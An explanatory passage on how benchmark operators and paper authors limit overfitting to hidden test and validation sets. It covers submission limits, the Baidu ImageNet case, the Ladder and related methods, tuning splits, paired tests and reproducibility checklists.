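A line fitted to true accuracy against reported accuracy has a slope of exactly 1, and the field's true accuracy rose by two points. But papers A and C made no real improvement, and a replication that measured only the overall trend would not reveal this.

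*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes an entry to a competition whose public score was computed on 103 images. Decisions with large effects on the public score also helped on the private data, but those with small effects did not. The paper estimates that a public improvement of 0.003 corresponded to a private improvement only about 60% to 70% of the time, while effects above roughly 0.01 tended to carry over.

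*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a Kaggle entrant's submission with the best private score, 0.860, scored 0.844 on the public leaderboard. The entrant's best public scores were between 0.852 and 0.856, so choosing by public score would have ruled out the best model over a difference of about 0.01.

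## How leaderboard operators protect hidden test data

Leaderboard operators can protect a hidden test set by limiting how many scores each user gets, reducing what each score reveals, or replacing the questions. They can't stop researchers from overfitting a public validation set.

### Submission limits

Published limits range from several submissions a day to one for the whole competition.

| Benchmark | Limit | Roughly per month |
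|---|---|---|
| Volvo Discovery Challenge (2024) | Five a day | 150 |
| ImageNet (2014) | Two a week | 9 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | Two a day and six a month | 6 |
| RAFT | One a week | 4 |
| UNICORN, validation phase (2025) | Two overall | – |
| ULS23, final phase (2024) | One successful submission overall | – |

According to the formulas for selection bias and for the majority vote of random guesses, allowing 100 submissions instead of 1,000 cuts the gain from the majority vote by about two thirds, but the selection bias among equally good systems by less than a quarter. A stricter limit therefore reduces the gain from deliberately combining many scores much more than it reduces the effect of ordinary luck. It also makes researchers wait ten times as long for the same number of scores.

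No one appears to have run the same competition under different submission limits, so any particular limit can be justified only by theory and the organisers' judgement.

### Baidu and the ImageNet server

A submission limit works only if the operator knows who is submitting. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a server that accepted two submissions a week from each team, to discourage tuning on the test data. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu began to exceed this limit less than three months after the organisers wrote that they had "never had a problem with researchers abusing the system".

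In a notice dated May 19, 2015, ImageNet (2015) told researchers that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week. On June 2, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a Baidu team and reported that it had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

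The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other groups' results. They also "requested" that it not submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months, though this was not formally a ban. The request covered all the ImageNet tasks because the tasks shared some data.

Baidu's team at first apologised for a "mistake". After an inquiry, the company announced that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the submission limit. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu dismissed the team leader, introduced staff training and set up a scientific advisory board. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* identified the dismissed researcher as Ren Wu, lead author of the paper that reported the results.

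In a statement quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, Wu argued that the limit applied to each person, so five authors could make about 260 submissions. Even on that reading, the team broke the rule in March, when it made 40 submissions in five days. Five days can fall in at most two calendar weeks, in which five people could have made 20 submissions.

Baidu's extra submissions may not have improved its score much. The Register (2015) reported error rates of 4.58% for Baidu, 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. On 100,000 test images, the best-scoring of 200 equally good systems would have a measured error rate about 0.18 percentage points too low if the systems' errors were independent, or 0.12 points too low if their correlation were 0.6. With the 48 permitted submissions, the best score would already be 0.15 or 0.09 points too low, so breaking the limit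 added only about 0.03 points to this effect.

The organisers were also concerned that the team could have used test scores to decide which methods to develop further. That could have helped the team more, but we can't tell how much from the number of submissions alone.

### UNICORN's limit of two

Some limits have little to do with overfitting. UNICORN is a competition for medical foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. In June 2025, a participant posting as cdancette (2025) complained in *Validation* that the limit of two submissions overall to the validation phase was "very low". The participant's team had several versions of its model and couldn't tell which to enter, so cdancette asked for a separate validation set that allowed more attempts.

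An organiser replied that the limit was mainly due to the high cost of running foundation models, especially on images. It applied only to the encoder, the large part of the system that turns an image into numbers. Teams could rerun the same encoder with different adaptors, which use those numbers for particular tasks, without using up a submission. The organiser advised teams to compare versions on their own machines first and said more submissions might be possible near the end.

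Exempting the adaptors is a sensible way to save computing time, but the limit then gives little protection against overfitting, because a team can still try many adaptors on the same validation data and keep the best. Teams get only two scores for choosing between encoders, so they have to rely on local tests for that choice.

### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle ranks entrants by their scores on a private part of the test set, so overfitting the public part does not improve their rank. Blum and Hardt point out that this protects only the private ranking and that public scores can still be inflated. When they wrote, Kaggle also rounded scores, but only to the nearest 0.00001, which is far too fine to hide useful information.

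Splitting the test set into public and private parts makes the scores on each part less precise than scores on the whole set. In a Kaggle competition on photo quality, 3,600 of the 12,000 test items counted towards the public leaderboard and 8,400 towards the private one. The standard error was about 1.8 times as large on the public part, and 1.2 times as large on the private part, as it would have been on all 12,000 items.

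Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leading public submission with each of the next nine. After they corrected for nine comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. The private data was fresh but too small to distinguish most of the top ten from the leader. The winner's private score also contains some selection bias.

A private leaderboard works best for a competition with a deadline. Once the organisers reveal the private scores, entrants can use them to choose their next systems, so a permanent benchmark would soon need another private set.

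### Separate phases and fresh questions

Some organisers use different data for development and for the final ranking. *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which participants used language models to grade translations and summaries. The development phase ran for almost eight weeks, and its leaderboard did not affect the final ranking. The test phase lasted six days and used a newly collected test set.

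The organisers based the new questions on Wikipedia articles created after July 15, 2023. Some of the permitted models were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, released on July 17, so those models were unlikely to have been trained on the articles. A new test set therefore protects against contamination as well as adaptive overfitting.

Creating new test data costs money, and the new data may be less like the development data. Leiter and colleagues spent about €5,000 on human annotation. Their development data covered translation from English to German and from Chinese to English, while their test data covered English to German, Spanish and Chinese. A team's score could therefore fall between phases because the languages changed rather than because of overfitting.

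Even when the questions are similar, scores from different test sets are hard to combine. The makers of MultiRC, a reading task in SuperGLUE, released several test sets at different times. When Wang and colleagues listed earlier results, including the human score, they had to note that these came from only part of the test set SuperGLUE uses. Operators who regularly replace questions need to rerun old systems on the new questions, or the leaderboard will mix scores from different tests.

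The organisers of a 2026 competition on interpreting brain recordings planned a warm-up phase in July, a "sealed" final phase in August and a reproducibility audit of the top three entries in each track in October, according to a preview of its *Leaderboard*. An audit could catch a team that had trained on forbidden data or used extra accounts, which a new test set alone would not. But the preview also describes a public ranking that updates every 15 minutes during the sealed phase, so entrants could still adapt to the final test data unless the organisers limit submissions or hold back some of the scores.

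### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to make a public leaderboard reliable without a private set. For accuracy scores, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a margin, $\eta$.
2. The site shows the score of the first submission, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. If a later submission's exact score beats the score on display by more than $\eta$, the site shows the new score, again rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

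Here is an invented example with a margin of one percentage point. The entrant sees only the last column.

| Submission | Exact score | Score to beat | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | – | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 71 | 72 |
| 4 | 72.4 | 73 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 73 | 73 |

If a leaderboard updates an entrant's score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, an entrant whose score doesn't change can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse. This prevents the entrant from exploiting tiny differences, but it also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

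The guarantee covers only the score on display, which should be close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the display can change at most about $1/\eta$ times, and this limits how many different histories an entrant could see. The union bound then gives, for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items,

$$\Pr(\text{error} > \varepsilon + \eta) \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

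With a well-chosen margin, the error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even if the entrant uses every earlier reply to design the next submission. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

For a test set the size of MNLI's and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's formula guarantees an error of at most about 16 points with 95% confidence. If the site shows every exact score, the corresponding bound is 68 points, which is useless. But 16 points is still far too much for comparing leading systems, and the guarantee requires the operator to set a margin of about 5.5 points. Hardly any submission to a mature leaderboard improves on the last one by that much.

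For practical use, Blum and Hardt therefore propose a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two systems disagree on 5% of 9,800 questions, the margin is about 0.23 points. Blum and Hardt call this test "primarily heuristic", and their theorem doesn't cover it.

It did well in two trials. In the simulated competition described earlier, it kept the majority vote from scoring higher than the best random list would by chance.

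They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality competition. Among the top ten, two places changed on the private leaderboard and three on the public one. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the Ladder would have done little harm to the ranking. This trial doesn't show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting in a real competition, because this competition had little overfitting to prevent. The entrants had also seen ordinary scores while making their submissions, and might have worked differently with less feedback.

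### An attack on small test sets, and LadderBoot

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the Ladder still reveals too much when the test set is small. Their attack builds a prediction model one input feature at a time:

1. The attacker submits a separate model for each feature and notes which one caused the last improvement on the leaderboard.
2. The attacker keeps that feature and submits models that combine it with each of the others.
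3. The attacker again keeps the feature that caused the last improvement, and repeats the process.

In a simulation of this with 1,000 useless features, the leaderboard error fell to about 0.4 after ten rounds, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. The expected error on the final data was still about 1.

The attack's conditions were extreme, with only about 40 samples in the leaderboard data and almost 10,000 submissions needed for ten rounds. Even a generous submission limit would have stopped it, but medical competitions often have small datasets.

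LadderBoot defends against attackers by adding noise to every score it reports. The operator draws $b$ random samples from the leaderboard data, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and shows the submission's average score across them. If a submission doesn't improve on the best, the site shows a newly computed noisy score for the previous best, so the displayed score changes every time and an attacker can't easily spot a real improvement.

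The noise shrinks as $b$ grows. In experiments by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 10 samples hid the improvements well, but 100 or more did not. LadderBoot reduced overfitting in all nine combinations of settings they tested. However, an attacker can remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the replies, so the researchers still recommend limiting submissions or rejecting those that are nearly identical. They suggest, as a rough guide and not a proven limit, that a competition that now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300.

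### Attacks that use known answers

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) points out that LadderBoot has no better theoretical guarantee than the Ladder. He also describes an attack that doesn't depend on a small test set.

The Ladder normally defeats the majority vote because random lists soon stop beating the best score, so the attacker gets no more information. But an attacker who already knows the answers to an easy fifth of the questions can get around this. The attacker starts by getting all of these wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more with each new random list until the site shows another score. Since the attacker knows how much the corrections added, they can work out how well the random guesses did. With a margin of one point, 20 points of easy questions allow at most about 20 such scores, and a smaller margin allows more.

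Hardt uses this idea to prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of test items, if the scores it shows are always close to the exact ones. His alternative, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any new score it shows. This lowers the error to the order of $n^{-2/5}$. For 10,000 test items, the two rates are 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

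In his simulations, adding noise three times as large as the standard error of a random answer list's score mostly defeated the majority-vote attack. For 10,000 questions with two possible answers, that is 1.5 percentage points, enough to reorder many leading systems. The noise would make honest entrants' scores less accurate even if nobody attacked the leaderboard.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a method called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It gives researchers information about the held-out data only when a model does noticeably better or worse on it than on the training data.

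Suppose the threshold is two points, the noise in it is too small to matter, and the operator allows ten corrections.

| Model | Training score | Held-out score | Reply | Corrections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 10 |
| B | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 10 |
| C | 95.0 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 9 |

For models A and B, the training and held-out scores are within two points of each other, so the operator returns the training score. The researcher learns only that this score is close to the held-out score. Model C has overfitted its training data, so the operator returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from the researcher's remaining corrections. When no corrections remain, the operator stops answering.

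The operator also needs to add new random noise to the threshold for each model. Otherwise a researcher could submit slightly different models near the threshold and work out the held-out score from which ones triggered a correction.

The number of models a researcher can check may grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit. But the guarantee needs a huge amount of data. To check $m$ models to within $\tau$, with a budget of $B$ corrections and a probability of error of at most $\beta$, the constants in the theorem of Dwork and colleagues imply that it is enough to have

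$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

held-out items. For 1,000 models, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of just one correction, that is about seven million items. The proof covers the worst case, so much smaller sets may be enough in practice, but this guarantee is no use for a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

Many large models fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every one would trigger a correction and the budget would soon run out. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training data. An operator could instead start with the public validation score and use the hidden test set to confirm or correct it. Researchers could then check dozens of validation scores while learning little about the test answers. This would work well only if the validation and test sets were very similar. On QQP, where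 BERT's F1 score was 16 points lower on test data than on validation data, every submission would trigger a correction.

### Who uses these methods

No major leaderboard appears to have adopted the Ladder or the reusable holdout. In 2015, Blum and Hardt wrote that it would be interesting to try the Ladder in a real competition. A year later, Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use their versions in DREAM, a series of biomedical competitions, but whether they did is unclear. The closest recent use is the experiment in which Bertran and colleagues told AI agents only whether they had beaten their previous best score.

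Operators have good reasons to prefer submission limits and private leaderboards to the Ladder or noisy scores. A submission limit is easy to explain, and a private leaderboard gives every entrant an exact final score. With the Ladder, entrants who make small but real improvements would see no change in their scores, and with noisy scores they might drop a place by chance. Operators may also see little need for more complicated protections, because Kaggle's records suggest that overfitting on large, randomly divided test sets is usually mild.

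### When a server closes

All these protections depend on someone continuing to run the server. The Neural Latents Benchmark, which tests models of brain activity on seven datasets, had received hundreds of submissions over more than four years when it stopped taking them through the EvalAI website in January 2026. Its organisers could no longer host the challenge there, so they published the private test data for researchers to use on their own machines. The old leaderboard remains visible, but no new models can be added.

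The organisers warned that the change would make it easier to overfit to the test data. They had seen no group do this while the server limited submissions. They also hoped that easier testing would encourage researchers to report more, such as scores for several random seeds.

*GRAFT* (Ge and Xie, 2026), published later that year, shows both the benefit and the risk. It reports a record on one of the benchmark's datasets, recordings from a monkey making reaching movements. The main score measures how well a model predicts the activity of neurons it hasn't observed. GRAFT, which combines the predictions of many models, scored 0.3866, and the previous best system scored 0.3862.

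Ge and Xie say that they chose their settings, checkpoints and combination of models using validation data, and looked at test data only afterwards. Readers have to trust this account, since no server recorded when they used the test data. Ge and Xie also show that the score barely changes with the selection rule or the number of models combined. Combining 64 models, for instance, gives 0.3865. This is good evidence that they didn't get the result by searching for a lucky number of models. But their lead is only 0.0004, and they give no margin of error for it.

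Ge and Xie also measured how much each part of the design contributes by removing or changing one part at a time. The full model's results in this comparison match its test scores almost exactly, so they appear to have used test data here too. Under a strict submission limit, they would probably have had to use validation scores for the nine altered versions. Now anyone can get test scores for any number of versions, and a researcher who uses those scores to choose the next design will turn the old test set into another validation set.

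## How authors and reviewers can make validation scores comparable

Anyone can score models on a public validation set as often as they like, so how useful those scores are depends on how authors choose their models and what they tell readers. Some of the proposed remedies make validation scores less inflated, and others make them easier to compare across papers.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

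In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) proposed adding a fourth data split, the tuning set. Neural networks usually train for several epochs, and researchers keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. Choosing the checkpoint this way makes validation scores too high for comparing versions of a method.

Van der Goot argued that researchers had responded by comparing more versions on the test set. In a random sample of 100 papers from the language-processing conference ACL, the share that evaluated fewer than four new models on test data fell from half in 2010 to a quarter in 2020. If researchers choose checkpoints on a separate tuning set, they can compare versions on the validation set and keep the test set for confirming the main result.

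The same idea can protect a validation score when the test set is hidden. RTE has 2,490 training examples and 277 validation examples, so a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 277 training examples (11%) as a tuning set, which leaves 2,213 for training.
2. Train a model with each of 20 settings and score all 20 models on the tuning set.
3. Score only the winner on the official validation set, and report that score.

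If the 20 models are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's tuning score is about 2.3 points too high on average. The researcher instead reports the validation score, which doesn't have this bias because the official validation questions weren't used to choose the model. The choice is about as reliable as before because the tuning and validation sets are the same size.

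The validation score still has a standard error of about 2.75 points, and any split mismatch remains. Selection bias can also return later. If the researcher develops ten equally good methods this way and publishes the one with the best validation score, that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

A tuning set also can't undo earlier researchers' use of the same 277 questions, which may have influenced today's standard models and default settings. It can only slow further overfitting to those questions, by letting researchers score one model on them instead of 20. There is no sharp limit on how often a dataset can be used, but Van der Goot illustrates the benefit by imagining one. If a dataset could support a fixed number of evaluations, the number of papers that could use it would be that number divided by the average number of models per paper.

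Some recent papers similarly use separate data for making choices and reporting results. *MoGround* (2026), on models that process images and text, uses the first 400 questions of each existing benchmark for choices and questions 401 to 800 for reported results. It mostly keeps the questions in their published order, so other researchers can reproduce the split. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC* (2026), on assigning subject terms to German scientific literature, uses one validation set to monitor training, another to tune settings, and a separate test set.

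### What a tuning set costs

Setting aside a separate tuning set leaves less data for training. Van der Goot measured the effect with two parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, on nine datasets. One condition used the validation set to choose both checkpoints and settings. The other used a tuning set of 1,000 sentences to choose checkpoints, and also trained the final model on those sentences. Test scores did not differ significantly on any dataset.

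In an addendum to *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot repeated the comparison with at most 2,000 training sentences and again reported no significant differences. However, the results for one parser include gains of 9.3 points on Chinese and 4.7 on Russian with the tuning set. Differences that large would almost certainly be significant on 1,000 test sentences, so the table or the significance test probably contains an error. The other 16 differences are at most 1.4 points and go in both directions.

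By contrast, Lévesque's 2018 study of held-out selection data, which Schneider and colleagues cite, found that having less data for the search led to worse models. This is a good reason not to divide a small dataset repeatedly. But the study measured how good the chosen model was, not whether its reported score was accurate. The RTE researcher also starts with an official validation set, sets aside only 277 training examples, and can put them back for the final training run.

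Putting the tuning examples back into the training data leaves no tuning set for choosing the final checkpoint. Van der Goot originally advised choosing it on the validation set. This works if the final score comes from the test set, but if a paper reports validation scores, choosing the checkpoint this way brings back the bias that the separate tuning set removed.

Van der Goot's undated blog post *Reflections on the tune split* offers a better solution for this case. After several experiments, van der Goot found the extra split frustrating, as it required plenty of data, another round of training and a new way of dividing each dataset. The post suggests treating the number of epochs as an ordinary setting, choosing it once and keeping the last checkpoint of every run. The RTE researcher could choose the number of epochs on the tuning set, then train on all 2,490 examples without looking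 at validation scores.

If the researcher cannot spare 277 examples even temporarily, they can choose by cross-validation on the training data, which requires training each setting several times. Drawing a new random split of the training data for each setting takes less compute. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) reports that this often makes a single split competitive with cross-validation. Schneider and colleagues found that new splits can inflate the winning score more, but this does little harm if the researcher reports a fresh validation score instead.

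### When other papers report inflated scores

A researcher who uses a tuning set may look worse than one who doesn't. If two groups have equally good methods for RTE and each tries 20 settings, the group that reports its best validation score will appear about 2.3 points ahead of the group that chooses its setting on a tuning set. Reviewers who expect a new method to beat the published record will favour the first group.

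*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* proposes a different solution to this problem. It would let researchers choose models on the data they report if older papers did the same, provided that they say so. The proposal rests on the finding that rankings barely changed when every model had 30 attempts, but models in published papers seldom get the same number of attempts. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which a model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

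To get most of the benefit of both approaches, authors can choose a model on the tuning set, fix that choice, and then score all 20 models on the official validation set. The chosen model's score is the main result. Authors can also report the highest of the 20 scores, labelled as such, for comparison with older papers that reported the best of about 20.

### Validation and test scores together

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Show Your Work* that leaderboards show validation scores for every system they test. They point out that the top systems on GLUE differed by about a tenth of a point on test data, while a system's own validation and test scores could differ by a point or more. Someone who rebuilds a published system and has only its test score must use a submission to check whether the new version works as well. If the validation score is also published, they can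 check without making a submission.

Having both scores also prevents the mistake of comparing one system's validation score with another's test score, but it doesn't remove inflation.

*Submitting your test set predictions*, from the genomics benchmark guanine, gives researchers more unusual advice. It tells them never to publish because of a high test score, but to publish because of a high validation score and note whether the test score is lower. This discourages people from searching for a lucky test result. Alone, however, it rewards a lucky validation result, so papers need to report the test score as prominently as the validation score.

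### The number of trials and the spread of results

Authors who report a best-of-k score should give k, counting every version whose validation score could have affected the choice, including checkpoints, seeds and settings from abandoned experiments. They should do this even for short searches, because choosing among just three settings on the test data gave a detectable advantage on RTE, MRPC and CoLA in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

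A paper that gives both the median and the best run, along with the individual scores, lets readers compare it with papers that report only one of them. Dodge and colleagues (2019) praise Phang and colleagues for showing the distribution of their validation results, which helped other researchers see how many restarts BERT needed on small tasks.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the usual estimate of expected validation performance, the measure introduced in *Show Your Work*, is biased downward because it can draw the same run twice. Averaging the maximum over every set of different runs avoids this bias. For five runs that score 79%, 80%, 80%, 81% and 85%, the expected best of two is 82.3% by this method and 82.0% by the original one.

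Both methods need scores from independent runs, such as runs with randomly chosen settings or seeds. They don't apply when a researcher uses each score to choose the next setting, as in much manual tuning. In that case, authors can still report the number of trials and describe the search.

### Equal tuning for baselines

A new method can look better because its authors tuned it more than the baseline. Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed this with two classifiers that rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. With fewer than ten tuning trials each, logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected validation accuracy. With more trials, a neural network overtook it. After 50 trials, the best score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

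Giving both methods the same number of trials is a sensible default, but it isn't always fair. Each neural network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics processor, and each logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. A researcher could train 25 logistic regressions in the time one neural network takes. Earlier researchers may also have learned more about good settings for one method than for the other, and that knowledge is hard to count.

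Dodge and colleagues (2019) also estimated how much tuning went into some published results. On SciTail, a task about whether one sentence implies another, random search needed about two trials to match the published score of a simple baseline and 20 to match that of the new model it was compared with. These estimates depend on the range of settings searched, but they suggest that the baseline received less tuning.

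A comparison between unequally tuned methods is still useful if the method with fewer trials scores higher, because extra tuning can't explain its lead. The reader can't tell how much of the lead came from the method itself when the one with more trials scores higher.

### Paired tests and released predictions

Authors should compare two systems question by question when both answer the same validation questions. Suppose system B gets 197 of RTE's 277 questions right and system A gets 194, a lead of 1.1 points. They disagree on 23 questions, of which B gets 13 right and A gets 10. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 10 would occur about 68% of the time, so this result is almost no evidence that B is better.

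The 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from −2.3 to 4.5 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a margin of 7.6 points either way, more than twice as wide. Even with pairing, a one-point lead at this rate of disagreement would need about 3,200 questions to reach the usual threshold for significance.

The test assumes that the authors chose neither system by its score on these questions, so it works best alongside a tuning set. It also compares only two particular trained models. To show that one method is generally better than another, the authors need several seeds for each.

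Readers can do this calculation only if they have each system's answers. For RTE, that is a file of 277 predictions per model. Authors can publish their validation predictions freely because the correct answers are already public. Later researchers can use these predictions to run paired tests without retraining the models. They can also rescore old systems if someone corrects the answer key, as BIRD's organisers did. They can do neither with a hidden test server that returns only a total score.

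The remedies solve different problems, so authors usually need several of them.

| Remedy | Effect on inflation | Effect on comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tuning set | Removes bias from choices made on that set | Helps if the other papers use one too |
| Both validation and test scores | None | Lets readers compare scores from the same set |
| Number of trials | None, but readers can estimate the bias | Shows unequal searches |
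| Median or mean of runs | Removes bias from picking the best run | Helps if the other papers report the same statistic |
| Equal tuning budgets | None | Makes the bias more nearly equal |
| Intervals and paired tests | None | Show which differences are too small to trust |
| Released predictions | None | Make paired tests and rescoring possible |

### What conferences require

Dodge and colleagues (2019) turned their recommendations into a checklist, and several language-processing conferences adopted versions of it from 2020. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* covers details of the data splits, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of each setting, how its value was chosen, and summary statistics such as means and error bars. It also includes the "corresponding validation performance for each reported test result". This item is useful for papers with test scores,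 but it requires nothing of a paper that reports only validation scores.

Authors had to fill in the checklist, but they could answer "no" to any item and didn't have to include the information in their papers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the ACL conferences, later introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which also covers ethics. One of its questions is whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. Making this clear in papers would resolve much of the confusion over best-of-k scores.

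NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a similar checklist. Authors state whether they describe their data splits and how they chose their settings, and whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. They can answer "no" if they give a reason, for example that repeated runs would take too much computation. NeurIPS reminds reviewers in its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

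The same guidelines direct reviewers to consider whether benchmark papers deal adequately with overfitting and whether new evaluation methods are statistically sound. These criteria are for a track about datasets and evaluation, so they don't cover most papers that introduce a method and report its validation scores. Neither conference's checklist forbids authors from reporting the score they used to choose their model.

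Evaluation standards are stricter about the split. OLMES specifies which set to use for each of its ten benchmarks, and *Eval Factsheets* provides a form for describing a benchmark's data. Such standards help ensure that models answer the same questions, but a developer can follow OLMES exactly and still publish the score of the best of 100 versions.

### Whether authors comply

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. As an earlier baseline, they used 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that Dodge and colleagues (2019) had themselves checked.

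| Information | 2018 papers that included it | 2020–21 authors who said they included it |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | 92% | Most |
| Validation score | 24% | At least half |
| Number of tuning trials | 10% | Less than half |
| Spread or average of scores | 10% | Less than half |

Reporting probably improved, but the two columns aren't directly comparable because the data for the later papers are self-reported. Magnusson and colleagues cite a check of such self-reports at NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors said they had provided code but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. In the language-processing data, the 664 submissions with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than average, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors had simply clicked through the form.

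The answers also changed little from one conference to the next. Magnusson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that progress had stalled, though a single year is a short period for judging this. They recommended publishing the completed checklists so that readers could hold authors to them, and ACL planned to do so in 2023.

Many authors don't say which split their scores come from. When counting test evaluations, van der Goot often had to infer this from the analysis or the code, especially for the 2020 papers. Code can also be misleading. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* found that the software for three well-known image models labels ImageNet validation scores as "test" scores.

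No similar count appears to exist for papers since 2021, so we don't know whether the newer checklists have improved matters.

### A model results statement

A few sentences are enough to report everything a reader needs. This example uses invented results on RTE:

> We compared 20 settings of method B and 20 of the baseline on 277 examples from the training set. We then fixed one setting for each method, including the number of epochs, and trained each on all 2,490 training examples with five seeds chosen in advance. On the official validation set (277 examples), median accuracy was 71.1% for method B (range 69.0% to 73.3%) and 70.0% for the baseline (67.9% to 72.2%). The median runs differed by 1.1 points (95% paired interval −2.3 to 4.5). On the hidden test set, the median run of method B scored 69.4% and that of the baseline scored 68.8%. We had not scored any earlier version of method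 B on the validation set. The predictions of all ten models are available with our code.

The authors of this statement can't claim that method B is better, but another group could combine their results with its own.

Most papers give less information, so a reader has to judge a claimed gain from the split, the number of questions and the number of trials. If a paper reports a one-point gain over a baseline, the reader should first check that both scores come from the same split. If one is a validation score and the other a test score, the gain can't be interpreted, because the difference between the two sets can easily change a score by more than a point.

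If the split is the same, n and k are the next things to check. The figures below assume accuracies of 70% on RTE and 86% on MNLI, and a correlation of 0.8 between the systems' errors. The last two rows assume all versions are equally good.

| A one-point validation gain | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Validation questions (n) | 277 | 9,815 |
| Extra correct answers | 3 | 98 |
| 95% margin for the difference | ±3.4 points | ±0.4 points |
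| Expected gain from luck, best of 20 against best of five | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected gain from luck, best of 20 against a single run | 2.3 points | 0.3 points |

On RTE, the gain is well within the margin of error, and a modest difference in tuning could produce nearly all of it. On MNLI, the gain is more than twice the margin of error, and even comparing the best of 20 runs with a single run would leave about 0.7 points unexplained. The reader would still want results from several seeds before concluding that the method itself is better.

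If the paper doesn't report k, the number of versions tried, the reader can work out how large it would have to be for luck to explain the gain. On RTE, the best of three equally good versions scores about a point higher than a single run on average. On MNLI, even the best of 1,000 would score only about half a point higher.
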